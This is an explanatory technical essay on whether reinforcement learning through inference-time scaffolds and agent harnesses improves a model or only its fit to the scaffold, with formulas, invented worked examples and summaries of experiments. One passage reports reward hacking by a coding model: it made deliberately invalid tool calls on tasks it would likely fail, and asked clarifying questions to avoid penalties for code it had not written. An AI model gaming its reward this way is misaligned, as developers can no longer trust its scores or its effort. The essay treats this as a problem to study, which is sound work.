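# Training on rewards earned through inference-time scaffolds: does the model improve, or only its fit to the scaffold?

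## How a scaffold enters the reward, and how to tell where a gain lies

Reinforcement learning trains an AI model by letting it attempt tasks, scoring the attempts, and changing the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Developers use it on image generators, game-playing programs and language models. The model often makes its attempts within a scaffold, which is any addition around the model at inference (when the model runs, as opposed to when its weights change) that alters what the model produces or sees. For example, a sampling rule may keep the best of several answers, a search procedure may look several moves ahead, or a program around a language model may give it tools and run the commands it writes.

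The score then depends on both the model and the scaffold. A rising training curve doesn't show whether the model has got better at the task, got better at working with that one scaffold, or found a trick that earns reward without doing the work.

### Policy, rollout and reward

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) introduces the vocabulary with a thermostat that should keep a room at 70°F. The thermostat reads the temperature and switches the heater on or off. It earns a reward of 1 when the room is within 2° of the target and 0 otherwise. Its policy is the rule that gives each action a probability at each temperature. At first it switches the heater roughly at random, but over many episodes the policy shifts towards heating the room when it is cold.

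In a language model, the weights serve as that rule by giving every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) a probability. A rollout is one complete attempt. For a chat answer, it is one prompt and one reply, but for a coding agent it can be very long. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), on a coding model from the software company Cursor, describes a rollout as a series of actions, each of which calls tools (for example, to read a file or run a shell command) and gets a response. The reward depends on whether the final code is correct, succinct and in line with good engineering practice.

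The policy gradient turns those rewards into new weights. In its basic form it is

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t (G_t - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $J$ for the expected reward, $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ for the probability of action $a_t$ in situation $s_t$, $G_t$ for the reward that followed, and $b$ for a baseline, usually some kind of average. The last factor is the direction in which to move the weights to make the action more likely. So the update raises the probability of actions whose reward beat the baseline and lowers the rest. Subtracting $b$ makes the update less noisy, and it leaves the average update unchanged so long as $b$ does not depend on the action.

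GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, takes its baseline from other attempts at the same task. The model attempts the task $G$ times, and attempt $i$ gets the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose a model tries eight times to fix a bug and two attempts pass the tests. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success gets an advantage of roughly +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. Every token in an attempt gets that attempt's advantage. If all eight attempts pass or all eight fail, the advantages are zero and the rewards for that task don't change the model. *V-GRPO* (2026) applies the same comparison to denoising models, the family behind many image generators, and treats all the steps of generating an image as a single action.

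### Four kinds of scaffold

The usual scaffold for image generation is guidance. Under classifier-free guidance (CFG), given a prompt such as "a red bicycle in snow", the generator makes two predictions at each step, one with the prompt and one without, and the sampler exaggerates the difference between them. This makes the image follow the prompt more closely without changing the model's weights.

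Sampling rules determine which of a model's possible outputs are kept. With best-of-N, a model might write 32 solutions to a maths problem, and a scorer keeps the one it rates highest.

Search explores consequences before committing. A chess network suggests promising moves, and a search procedure plays out continuations of each before it picks one.

The scaffold of a language-model agent is called a harness. *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the code that wraps the model and determines what input the model receives and what happens to its outputs. *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Bai, Song and colleagues, 2026) divides it into five parts: system prompt, tool interface, observation, context management and workflow. For example, a coding harness gives the model standing instructions,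 runs the shell commands the model writes, trims their output before passing it to the model, summarises old history when space runs short, and controls when the run ends.

Harnesses affect performance considerably even before a model is trained through them. Bai and colleagues tested the small open model Qwen3-4B, without further training, on a benchmark of general office-style tasks. Its success rate averaged 18.1% across 18 harness configurations they designed, and was 33.9% under Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness.

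Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the reward of outputs drawn from the policy. Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models*, write the scaffolded version as

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P,\; y \sim I(\pi,x)}\,[R(x,y)]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the output that earns the reward $R$, and $I$ is the inference strategy, which takes the policy and the prompt and returns the final output. The only change is where $y$ comes from, but that can change which policy is best. A model that gets many tries at a maths problem may do better by trying different approaches than by repeating its best guess.

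A harness rewrites each observation $o$ before the model reads it and limits the actions $a$ that the model can take. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) writes this as $\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid o) = \text{LLM}_\theta(\cdot \mid \text{harness}(o))$ with $a \in \mathcal{A}_{\text{harness}}$.

The scaffold can also affect the comparison between attempts. *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents* (Le, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a task on which every attempt succeeds under harness A and every attempt fails under harness B. If GRPO compares attempts within each harness, all the advantages are zero. If it pools attempts from both harnesses, the update reinforces whatever the model did under A, which may include habits that only make sense with A's tools.

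### Why developers leave the scaffold on

Developers train a model with its scaffold on mostly because users will have it on too. Cursor trains Composer 2 in the same scaffold, or harness, that the deployed model uses, to minimise the mismatch between training and use. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026), a training framework, calls the practice "harnessed agentic RL". The programmer Willison (2026) quotes an OpenAI employee as saying that Codex models, the company's coding line, learn "in the presence of the harness".

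An experiment also supports this. Kim and colleagues trained agents on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, under three harnesses that provided different amounts of help. The sparse one described each tool in a line. A richer one also listed, at every step, the tools that would work, and the richest added fuller descriptions and a note of what the agent was carrying. With a 7-billion-parameter model and GRPO, training under each of the two richer harnesses beat training under the sparse one and then switching to that richer one, by 20.7 and 22.5 points. The simulator supplied the list of working tools, so these harnesses provided more help than many real ones could. The result is a good reason to train with the scaffold on, but it also raises the question of how much of such a gain would remain without it.

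### Three meanings of "exploiting" a scaffold

Exploiting a scaffold is not necessarily a fault, because a model can do it by using the scaffold well. Chow and colleagues trained Gemma 2B, a small Google model, specifically for best-of-N, which samples N answers and keeps the best. The model learned to mix its best answers with more varied ones, and its accuracy on a set of competition maths problems rose from 26.8% to 30.8% with N = 32.

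The model can also come to depend on the scaffold. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), on another coding model, describes signs of this after training in a single harness. The model sticks to one format for tool calls, and parsing failures rise when the format changes. It relies on the order in which the harness presents the history. It also depends on prompts from the harness to reflect or stop, and plans badly without them. These are a developer's diagnoses, given without measurements, but each could be tested.

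A model can also game the reward through the scaffold. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports two cases from Cursor's training on live user sessions. The training pipeline originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to avoid the negative reward by making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. This stopped when the team began counting those calls as negative examples. Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it could not be penalized for code it hadn't written.

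A model that uses a scaffold well often depends on it too, since good use concerns performance with the scaffold present and dependence concerns performance when it is removed or changed. Reward hacking is a failure of the reward to measure what the developers wanted. Removing the scaffold may not reveal it, so someone has to inspect what the model did.

### The four-score accounting

To locate a gain, score the model before and after training, with and without the scaffold. The numbers below are invented.

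| | Before training | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare model | 40 | 44 | +4 |
| With scaffold | 55 | 70 | +15 |
| Scaffold's contribution | 15 | 26 | +11 |

The bare model is the model without the scaffold in question, and its gain of 4 points is improvement of the bare model. The other 11 of the 15 points are fit. In symbols, with $B$ for bare and $S$ for scaffolded scores,

$$\text{fit} = (S_{\text{after}} - S_{\text{before}}) - (B_{\text{after}} - B_{\text{before}})$$

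which is the same as the growth in the scaffold's contribution.

The two scores after training, 70 with the scaffold and 44 without it, don't show how much of the 26-point gap came from training. The scaffold already added 15 points to the untrained model's score, so training widened the gap by only 11. Fit can also be negative, for example when distillation (training the model to reproduce its own scaffolded outputs) raises the bare score faster than the scaffolded one.

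Fit is a remainder, so it can include real skills as well as overfitting. Suppose a coding model gets better at reading the error messages from failed tests, a skill that is useful in any harness that runs tests. A bare model has no test output to read, so the whole improvement counts as fit, as do habits tied to one harness and any gaming of the reward. The split also doesn't measure the harness's ceiling, which is the best return any policy could reach under it, or the mismatch, which is the return a given policy loses by departing from the best one.

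### Removal tests and transfer tests

A removal test keeps the trained weights fixed and scores the model with and without the scaffold. *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026) ran one on a coding agent whose harness changed during training. One teacher model wrote task-specific skills for the agent, while another revised its tools and hooks. The gains from the skills remained after the skills were removed. Removing the tools and hooks lowered the score by up to 7.7 percentage points. This drop is the same kind of measurement as the 26 in the table above, so it includes any gain the same tools would have given an untrained model.

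Testing an agent with no scaffold at all is often meaningless, because a coding model without a harness cannot open a file. The "bare" condition then has to use a thinner harness, which makes the test more like one that swaps in a different scaffold.

A transfer test keeps the weights fixed and swaps in a scaffold that the model did not train with. It can reveal general skills, such as reading error messages, that a removal test hides. Bai and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO in one fixed harness and then tested it in others. On the office-style tasks, its average score across 18 configurations not used in that training rose by 19.3 points, from 18.1% to 37.3%. Under Claude Code, its score rose by 5.1 points, from 33.9% to 39.0%. Most of the larger gain apparently did not carry over to Claude Code, which is outside the researchers' own family of harnesses, although the model also started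 from a much higher score there and may have had less room to improve.

Failing either test does not prove that the model lacks the skill. Kim and colleagues changed the form of the tool calls in ALFWorld after training, so that `Go(receptacle="drawer 1")` became `ReceptacleControl(action="navigate_to", target="drawer 1")`. The success rate of a 7-billion-parameter agent, trained under the sparse harness with a variant of GRPO that also credits individual steps, fell by 47.8 points, and 81.2% of its calls came back as "Invalid tool format". It wrote calls like `GoTo("countertop 1")`, which was a sensible step but used a tool that did not exist. The agent may still have known how to do the chores. We can't tell from the success rate alone, so it helps to count malformed calls separately. The agent trained under the richest harness got the format right in 95.7% of its calls and still lost 17.3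 points. About a third of those well-formed calls were impossible in the situation at hand, so its remaining trouble was mostly something other than format.

Changes in points are also hard to interpret when scores are near 0 or 100. In Le and colleagues' experiments, average solve rates ranged from 2.14% under one harness to 9.27% under another, and a model that solves 2% of tasks can lose at most 2 points. In another invented case, the bare score rises from 2 to 4 and the scaffolded score from 50 to 60. Measured in points, 8 of the 10 points gained with the scaffold are fit. Measured in odds, the bare model improved more, because its odds of success roughly doubled while the scaffolded odds rose by half. Even the sign of the fit can therefore depend on the choice of units when scores are near the ends of the scale.

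The estimate of fit is also noisier than any single score, because it combines four of them. On a 500-task benchmark, a score around 50% has a standard error of about 2.2 points. Combining four independent scores gives fit a standard error of about 4.5 points, so an estimate of 11 would be distinguishable from zero, but not by a wide margin. Running all four measurements on the same tasks usually reduces this error somewhat.

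Whether fit to the scaffold is a problem depends on where the model will run. If it will always run in the same scaffold, 11 points gained from fit are as useful to a user as 11 points gained any other way, provided they did not come from gaming the reward. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a model that has to work in harnesses it was not trained in, and warns that training in only one harness may tie the model's strategies to it. Many real deployments probably fall in between, since a developer who keeps the same harness will still update its tools.

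## Theory: what a policy learns from a reward earned through a harness

The four-score accounting shows where a gain went after training. We can also predict this before training by working out from the objective which behaviours the reward favours when the model is scored through a scaffold.

### What the gradient rewards

Write $T_\pi(z \mid x)$ for the probability that the scaffold returns the final output $z$ when it runs policy $\pi$ on prompt $x$. For a single prompt, the scaffolded objective from the previous section becomes

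$$J(\pi) = \sum_z R(x,z)\,T_\pi(z\mid x)$$

and the chain rule gives its gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_y \tilde R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y\mid x), \qquad \tilde R(x,y) = \sum_z R(x,z)\,\frac{\partial T_\pi(z\mid x)}{\partial \pi(y\mid x)}$$

Training treats each model output $y$ as if its reward were $\tilde R$, which measures how much the final result improves when $y$ becomes slightly more likely. $\tilde R$ equals $R$ without a scaffold, but the two can differ a lot with one. Suppose a second program revises every draft the model writes. A rough draft that the program turns into an excellent answer has a high $\tilde R$, even if the draft itself is not worth reading. Polishing a draft does not raise its $\tilde R$ if the program would have added the same polish anyway.

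Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *InfAlign*, proved a version of this for training that also penalises the model for moving away from a reference model. For any such inference procedure, the best policy solves an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem with a transformed reward. When $T_\pi$ is differentiable, that reward has the form of $\tilde R$, with the chance of beating the reference model's scaffolded output in place of $R$. The catch is that the transformed reward depends on the policy it is supposed to produce, and computing it exactly is infeasible for a language model. They therefore used approximations fitted to particular procedures. One was best-of-N. Another was its opposite, worst-of-N, which stands for an attacker who keeps retrying until the model gives a harmful answer. The fitted rewards improved win rates under these procedures by up to 3–8%. (The pass@k gradients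 that some developers use for repeated sampling are another special case.)

Agent developers rarely compute $\tilde R$. They run the harness, score the result, and apply the ordinary policy gradient to the tokens the model wrote. This estimates the same gradient, provided that all of the model's tokens are included and the weights affect the outcome only through them. The harness is then in effect part of the environment in which the model learns to act well. What the model learns also depends on the algorithm. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) proves that direct reward maximisation takes account of a wrapper that changes the agent's actions, whereas Q-learning, which learns a value for each action, ends up with the policy that would be best without the wrapper.

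### Why a step the scaffold performs goes unlearned

Suppose a coding harness silently repairs malformed tool calls. Whether the model writes a correct call or omits a bracket, the harness executes the same command. $\tilde R$ is therefore equal for both outputs, so training on it does not favor the correct call.

The policy gradient may even reinforce the mistake. In a simple softmax policy with one parameter per output, each update changes the log odds of output $a$ over output $b$ in proportion to $A\,(\pi(a)-\pi(b))$, where $A$ is the advantage they share. When $A$ is positive, the update further favors whichever form the model already uses more often over the other.

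Research on robot control offers a formal treatment of the same problem. A safety filter there replaces each unsafe action with the closest safe one, so many unsafe actions can lead to the same next state and earn the same reward. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call this action aliasing in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*. They proved that an accurate estimate of an action's value does not change as an unsafe action moves toward its safe replacement. In a simplified quadrotor example, the policy's own actions never reached the safe set in 50 updates, although the best action was a safe one. A common remedy is to subtract a penalty that grows with the distance between the proposed and executed actions, which pushes the policy toward proposing safe actions itself.

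*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, recommends that when a tool inserts text into a language model's rollout, the loss should cover only the tokens the policy produced, so that tool outputs and retrieved passages contribute nothing. *Search-R1* (2025) trained models of 3 and 7 billion parameters to use a search engine, both with and without this rule, and found that training was more stable and the results were better with it. A model trained with the rule can learn when to search and how to use what the search returns, but nothing trains it directly to reproduce the retrieved facts without the search engine.

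The credit is missing only to the extent that the scaffold corrects the model's errors without lowering its expected reward. If the repair program fails on one malformed call in ten, or each repair uses one of a limited number of turns, correct calls earn somewhat more reward and the model has something to learn from. Developers can also penalise the errors directly, as in *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report*, whose reward penalises failed tool calls whether or not the task succeeds. A model may also generalise from related skills to one that the scaffold handles. So the argument predicts that the bare model will improve little on the step that the scaffold performs, but not that it will forget what it could already do.

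### What an optimal policy reveals about its harness

Missing credit concerns what the model fails to learn. In *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness*, Mu, Shen and Shu (2026) ask what it does learn and how much of that carries over when the harness changes.

They describe a harness $\mathcal I$ by three operations. It encodes the current situation $s$ as a context $c(s)$ for the model to read, decodes the model's reply $y$ into an action $d(y;s)$, and executes that action. Different replies can decode to the same action. For instance, a JSON object and a function-call string may both issue the same database query. The probability of an executed action is therefore a sum over replies:

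$$\Pi_{\theta,\mathcal I}(a\mid s) = \sum_{y:\,d(y;s)=a}\pi_\theta(y\mid c(s))$$

The harness enters this formula twice, through the context and through the decoder, so the same weights can behave as different policies under different harnesses. Mu and colleagues count every call to the model as a decision, including calls for retries and verification, and they include the harness's memory in the situation $s$.

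Training maximises a return that combines task reward with a penalty for departing from a reference policy:

$$J_{\mathcal I}(\Pi)=\mathbb E\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\,(r_t-\tau\,\ell_t)\Big],\qquad \ell_t=\log\Pi(a_t\mid s_t)-\log\pi^{\text{ref}}_{\mathcal I}(a_t\mid s_t)$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\ell_t$ measures how much more likely the policy makes the chosen action than the reference does. The factor $\gamma$ discounts later rewards, $\tau$ sets the strength of the penalty, and the reference is usually the model before training. A standard result gives the optimal policy for this objective. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the long-term value of taking action $a$ and acting optimally afterwards. Define the action score

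$$F^*(s,a)=Q^*(s,a)+\tau\log\pi^{\text{ref}}_{\mathcal I}(a\mid s)$$

Then the optimal policy is a softmax of the scores, $\Pi^*(a\mid s)\propto e^{F^*(s,a)/\tau}$, and the log odds of any two actions give back the difference between their scores:

$$\tau\log\frac{\Pi^*(a\mid s)}{\Pi^*(b\mid s)}=F^*(s,a)-F^*(s,b)$$

For example, suppose $\tau=0.1$ and two actions are worth 0.8 and 0.7. If the reference policy gives them equal probability, the optimal policy makes the better one about 2.7 times as likely as the worse one (a factor of $e^{1}$). If the reference policy makes the worse one four times as likely, the optimal policy still makes it roughly 1.5 times as likely. A score therefore depends on both how useful an action is under the harness and how readily the reference model takes it.

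A policy is "secretly a harness" in the sense that its action probabilities, once optimal, encode how strongly the harness favours each action over the others. But the policy contains none of the harness's code or tools, and we can't identify the harness from the policy's behaviour. Mu and colleagues show that infinitely many combinations of reference, reward and environment dynamics lead to the same scores. We also can't infer from the policy how good the harness is, because adding a constant to every reward raises the return without changing any decision.

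### Six harnesses on small web tasks

The result holds exactly only for a policy that is optimal in every situation, which no real model is. To see how close training gets, Mu and colleagues used tasks small enough for a program to list every situation an agent could reach and calculate the optimal policy. In the three task families they took from MiniWoB++, a collection of miniature web pages, the agent ticks the checkboxes that match given labels, ticks the ones that match by synonym, or clicks five numbered tiles in ascending order. An episode allows at most ten decisions and earns a reward of 1 for exact completion and 0 otherwise.

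| Harness | What it provides |
|---|---|
| H0 | One click or submission per decision |
| H1 | H0 plus batched clicks, which execute two clicks in one decision |
| H2 | H0 plus an automatic check before consequential actions; a rejection uses up the decision and switches the check off |
| H3 | H0 plus an optional tool that checks a proposed action |
| H4 | As H3, but a frozen language model gives the verdict |
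| H5 | H0 plus further instructions in the prompt |

The researchers trained Qwen3.5-2B, a small open model, separately under each of the six harnesses for 1,024 updates. Success rates rose under all six. The mean squared gap between the model's action scores and the optimal ones fell by 69% to 90%, and by almost the same amount on tasks not used in training. They then ran each trained model under all six harnesses. Under every harness, the model trained there had the smallest gap, so training had made the models' preferences specific to their harnesses.

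The conditions were unusually favourable. Each action had a single-token code, so the researchers could read the model's exact probability for every available action. They computed the policy gradient over all reachable situations instead of estimating it from sampled rollouts, and they gave half the training weight to situations other than the natural starting point. A coding agent trained on a few sampled attempts per task sees a tiny fraction of the situations it could meet, and its scores may be far from the optimum in most of them. The experiment also used one small model and apparently one training run per harness, and the error bars cover variation between tasks, not between runs.

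Still, this kind of specificity also appears in larger settings. *CHART* (2026) describes a search agent that learned to issue several queries at once. It did this on 91% of turns under its training harness, but on only 2% under harnesses without an instruction to do so.

### Why a trained policy fails under a new harness

A model may fail after a change of harness because the best actions have changed, because it never learned the old harness perfectly, or because the new harness makes it express different preferences. Mu and colleagues separate these exactly. Let $\hat F_{\theta,i}$ be the action scores that the model expresses under harness $i$, which they call its readout, and let $F^*_i$ be the optimal scores there, both shifted to average zero in each situation. Then

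$$\hat F_{\theta,2}-F^*_2=\underbrace{(F^*_1-F^*_2)}_{\text{target shift}}+\underbrace{(\hat F_{\theta,1}-F^*_1)}_{\text{training residual}}+\underbrace{(\hat F_{\theta,2}-\hat F_{\theta,1})}_{\text{readout drift}}$$

The equation is only an accounting identity, and its terms can cancel as well as add up. It becomes useful when an experiment holds one of the terms at zero.

The researchers did this with the model trained under H0, which reads each situation as a JSON object with fields such as the instruction, the page state and the available actions. In one version they reversed the order of those fields and changed nothing else. In others they turned the action menu into a list or reassigned the action codes. They also kept the reference policy's action probabilities fixed, so the optimal policy stayed the same to within numerical precision. The target shift is therefore zero, and any change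 in behaviour comes from readout drift.

| Presentation | Return $J$ | Mismatch $M$ | $J+M$ | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.423 | 0.015 | 0.438 | 85.0% |
| Reversed fields | −0.046 | 0.484 | 0.438 | 19.2% |
| Menu as list | 0.415 | 0.023 | 0.438 | 86.0% |
| Shifted codes | 0.289 | 0.148 | 0.437 | 57.1% |
| Reversed codes | 0.308 | 0.130 | 0.438 | 68.2% |
| Permuted codes | 0.328 | 0.110 | 0.438 | 67.6% |

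Reversing the fields changed the model's most probable action in 52% of situations and cut its success from 85.0% to 19.2%, even though the optimal decisions stayed the same. Turning the menu into a list, however, did almost no harm.

The same weights completed most of the tasks when the fields came in the familiar order, but in a removal or transfer test, a 66-point drop would look like evidence that the model had learned little about checkboxes and tiles. Removing a real scaffold usually changes the prompt's layout as well as the help available, so some of the resulting drop may be readout drift. Readout drift probably also explains part of the drop that Kim and colleagues measured after changing the tool-call format. The field-order result lends some support to the KAT-Coder developers' unmeasured diagnosis that their model had come to rely on the order of its context.

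### Ceiling and mismatch

The table's fourth column is constant (apart from one rounding difference) because of an identity. Suppose a policy makes one decision at situation $s$ and the optimal policy makes all the later ones. The return lost, compared with acting optimally throughout, is $\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\Pi(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\Pi^*(\cdot\mid s))$, where KL is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Each later decision that the policy makes for itself adds its own loss. Adding them up along the policy's own path gives

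$$J_{\mathcal I}(\Pi_\theta)=C-M,\qquad M=\tau\,\mathbb E\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\Pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s_t)\,\|\,\Pi^*(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)\Big]$$

Here $C$ is the harness's ceiling and $M$, short for $M(\theta,\mathcal I)$, is the policy's mismatch. The expectation is over the situations the policy reaches, so errors in common situations carry the most weight.

In the presentation experiment, the ceiling is 0.423 + 0.015 = 0.438 with the original order and −0.046 + 0.484 = 0.438 with the fields reversed, so the whole loss is due to mismatch. The return includes the penalty for departing from the reference, so it can be negative even though the model still completes 19.2% of tasks. Return and success can also move in opposite directions, as they did when the menu became a list.

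Training under a fixed harness changes only $M$, whereas changing the harness can change both terms. If a developer compares two harnesses using the same frozen model, the result mixes what each harness offers with how well that model uses it.

The ceiling depends on the reference model and the penalty as well as the harness. H5 has the same actions, dynamics and rewards as H0 and only adds instructions, yet its ceiling is 0.081 higher. The added instructions changed the reference model's behaviour, so the optimal policy under H5 incurs a smaller penalty for departing from it. With a different base model, the gap between the two ceilings would be different, and with no penalty ($\tau = 0$) the ceilings would be equal. The constant ceiling in the presentation experiment likewise depends on the researchers' decision to hold the reference fixed. The ceiling would probably have moved if the reference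 model had also had to read the reversed fields.

### When further training rescues a worse harness

A harness change can raise the ceiling but lower the return of a policy that isn't retrained. Mu and colleagues illustrate this with two actions. The original harness gives a reward of 1 for the first action and 0 for the second, and the revised one gives 0 for the first and $u$ for the second. The reference policy takes each action with equal probability, and $\tau=0.5$. The revised harness has the higher ceiling whenever $u>1$. But a policy that is optimal for the original harness takes the first action 88% of the time, so without retraining it does better under the revised harness only if $u$ exceeds $e^2$, or about 7.4. At $u=2$, the ceiling rises by about 0.95 while the frozen policy's return falls by 0.64.

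To work out when retraining pays, let $\theta_0$ be the model trained under harness 1 and $\theta_1$ the same model after further training under harness 2. The retrained model under harness 2 beats the original model under harness 1 exactly when

$$M(\theta_1,\mathcal I_2)<T,\qquad T=C_2-J(\theta_0,\mathcal I_1)=(C_2-C_1)+M(\theta_0,\mathcal I_1)$$

So retraining helps only if the mismatch it leaves is smaller than the rise in the ceiling plus the original model's mismatch. If $T$ is zero or negative, training under harness 2 cannot help.

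The batched-click harness, H1, has a ceiling only about 0.012 higher than H0's. The H0-trained model had a mismatch of 0.015 under H0, so the threshold $T$ is 0.027. Moving the model to H1 without retraining raised its mismatch to 0.137 and cut its success from 85.0% to 72.9%. After another 1,024 updates under H1, its mismatch fell to 0.019, below the threshold, and its success reached 88.2%. Its return was then only 0.008 higher than the original model's under H0, with a 95% interval of 0.001 to 0.014. The same amount of extra training under H0 left the return there almost unchanged, with success at 83.4%.

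These measurements also fill in the four-score table from the previous section, with H0 in place of the bare model.

| | Before H1 training | After H1 training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under H0 | 85.0% | 78.3% | −6.7 |
| Under H1 | 72.9% | 88.2% | +15.3 |

The fit is 22 points, more than the whole gain under H1, because the model got worse without batched clicks. Some of that loss is perhaps unsurprising, since the model had trained under H0 from the start and was already specialised to it. Even so, a model's score can rise under one harness while falling under a simpler one, even when the simpler harness's actions are a subset of the other's.

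The researchers then considered all 30 ways of moving a trained model from one of the six harnesses to another. A comparison with frozen weights rejected 22 of the moves. For 13 of these, $T$ was zero or negative, so the rejection was right. The researchers retrained the model for the other nine rejected moves.

| Move | Change in ceiling | Frozen change in return | Gain in return after retraining | Change in success, points |
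|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1→H5 | 0.068 | −0.054 | 0.085 | +9.0 |
| H0→H5 | 0.081 | −0.004 | 0.085 | +8.7 |
| H3→H1 | 0.078 | −0.040 | 0.083 | +11.7 |
| H4→H1 | 0.075 | −0.040 | 0.071 | +12.6 |
| H2→H5 | 0.038 | −0.018 | 0.045 | −0.5 |
| H1→H2 | 0.030 | −0.055 | 0.042 | +9.8 |
| H0→H1 | 0.012 | −0.110 | 0.008 | +3.1 |
| H4→H3 | −0.003 | −0.004 | −0.001 | +0.1 |
| H1→H0 | −0.012 | −0.060 | −0.002 | −2.5 |

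All seven moves that raised the ceiling ended with a higher return than the original pairing, and the two that lowered it gained nothing. The frozen comparison was therefore right about 15 of its 22 rejections and wrong about the other seven. It also predicted the size of the eventual gain poorly. H0→H5 and H4→H3 both lost 0.004 at first, but one later gained 0.085 and the other gained nothing.

Before retraining, Mu and colleagues recorded predictions for eight of the nine moves. They assumed that retraining would reduce the mismatch to the level of a model trained under the new harness from the start. All eight predictions had the right sign, and their rank correlation with the actual gains was 0.95, compared with 0.17 for the frozen change in return.

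Part of this success follows from the algebra, because the gain must be close to $T$ once the mismatch is small. The experiment also shows that ordinary further training did make the mismatch small, at 0.019 or less in all nine cases. That may be much easier to achieve with a two-billion-parameter model choosing from a short list of options than with a coding agent. The gains are also measured in regularised return, and for H2→H5 the return rose while task success fell slightly.

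### Estimates where nobody can compute the optimum

Outside such small tasks, a developer can't calculate the optimal policy and often sees only sampled actions. Mu and colleagues tried estimating the mismatch from samples on the web tasks, where they could check the answer. They sampled 256 starting trajectories and 1,024 actions at each situation these reached, which took about 42,600 model calls per task and condition. The method predicted the small return differences during retraining about ten times as accurately as running the policy and scoring it directly with the same number of calls. A version using about 360 calls misjudged the mismatch by up to 0.25, more than the entire effect of moving the model to batched clicks. The method also received the exact ceiling from the solver, whereas direct scoring had to estimate the full return.

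Their last experiment tests a frozen Qwen3.5-9B in five coding-agent harnesses on the 39 tasks of Terminal-Bench Lite, a benchmark of work in a command-line terminal. Because the optimum is unknown, the researchers used a stronger model, GPT-5.6-luna, as a stand-in. They recorded complete runs by both models on three of the tasks, sampled what each model would do next at every step, and sorted the replies into 13 categories, such as inspecting files, modifying them or planning. They used the stronger model's return as the estimated ceiling and the distance between the two models' choices as the estimated mismatch.

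| Harness | Ceiling estimate | Mismatch estimate | Difference | Accuracy on 39 tasks | Decisions per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminus-2 | 0.431 | 0.134 | 0.297 | 64.1 ± 5.1% | 4.9 |
| mini-SWE-agent | 0.631 | 0.335 | 0.296 | 59.8 ± 7.8% | 8.6 |
| DeepSeek Harness | 0.590 | 0.382 | 0.208 | 54.7 ± 3.9% | 8.6 |
| Pi coding-agent | 0.383 | 0.206 | 0.177 | 51.3 ± 2.6% | 6.6 |
| DeepAgents | 0.261 | 0.429 | −0.168 | 47.9 ± 3.9% | 14.2 |

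Ranking the five harnesses by the difference between the two estimates gives the same order as ranking them by accuracy, which neither estimate does alone. The table also suggests why some harnesses suit this model badly. DeepAgents has about the same mismatch per decision as Terminus-2, but the model makes nearly three times as many decisions with DeepAgents, so the losses accumulate.

This is much weaker evidence than the web-task results. A random ordering of five harnesses would match the accuracy ranking only once in 120 tries, which is some support. But the top two harnesses' estimates differ by 0.001, and their accuracies differ by less than the spread between runs. The estimates also come from three tasks, while the accuracies come from 39, and the 13 action categories don't distinguish a sensible edit from a disastrous one.

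The numbers can't be read as success rates either. In this set-up, the exact ceiling minus the exact mismatch would equal the model's probability of success, but the estimate for DeepAgents is negative. The method partly explains this, because a stand-in that isn't optimal gives too low a ceiling, and the mismatch formula gives an upper bound when the optimum is known. An exact version of the comparison ranked the six web harnesses perfectly for the same Qwen3.5-9B, but that result was guaranteed because the exact difference equals the probability of success.

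If the estimates are roughly right, a model could gain the most from training in mini-SWE-agent or DeepSeek Harness, much as was true of H1 before retraining. Mu and colleagues did not train a model under any of the five coding harnesses, so it is untested whether training would move either of those two ahead of Terminus-2.

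## Experiments on image generators trained with guidance

An image generator still works without guidance, unlike a coding model without its harness. Guidance strength is a single setting, so testing the model without guidance only requires changing one number. This makes image generators useful for checking whether a reward earned through a scaffold improves the underlying model, though few researchers have run the test.

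### What guidance does to the samples

A diffusion or flow model turns random noise into an image in a series of small steps. In the simplest version, developers make training examples by mixing a real image $x$ with noise $\epsilon$:

$$x_t = (1-t)\,\epsilon + t\,x$$

The mixture is pure noise at $t=0$ and the image at $t=1$. The velocity $v = x-\epsilon$ points from the noise to the image. Many pairs of image and noise give the same mixture, so the network learns the average velocity at each $x_t$. To generate an image, a sampler starts from fresh noise and follows the predicted velocity from $t=0$ to $t=1$, often in 10 to 40 steps.

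Write $v_c$ and $v_\varnothing$ for the two predictions that classifier-free guidance (CFG) combines, with the prompt and with an empty one. As *Particle Dynamics of Flow Matching and Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) describes, a single network learns both, because developers leave out the prompt in some of the training examples. The sampler then follows

$$v_w = v_\varnothing + w\,(v_c - v_\varnothing)$$

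With $w=1$ guidance is off and the sampler uses $v_c$ alone. With $w=4$ it exaggerates the difference between the two predictions fourfold.

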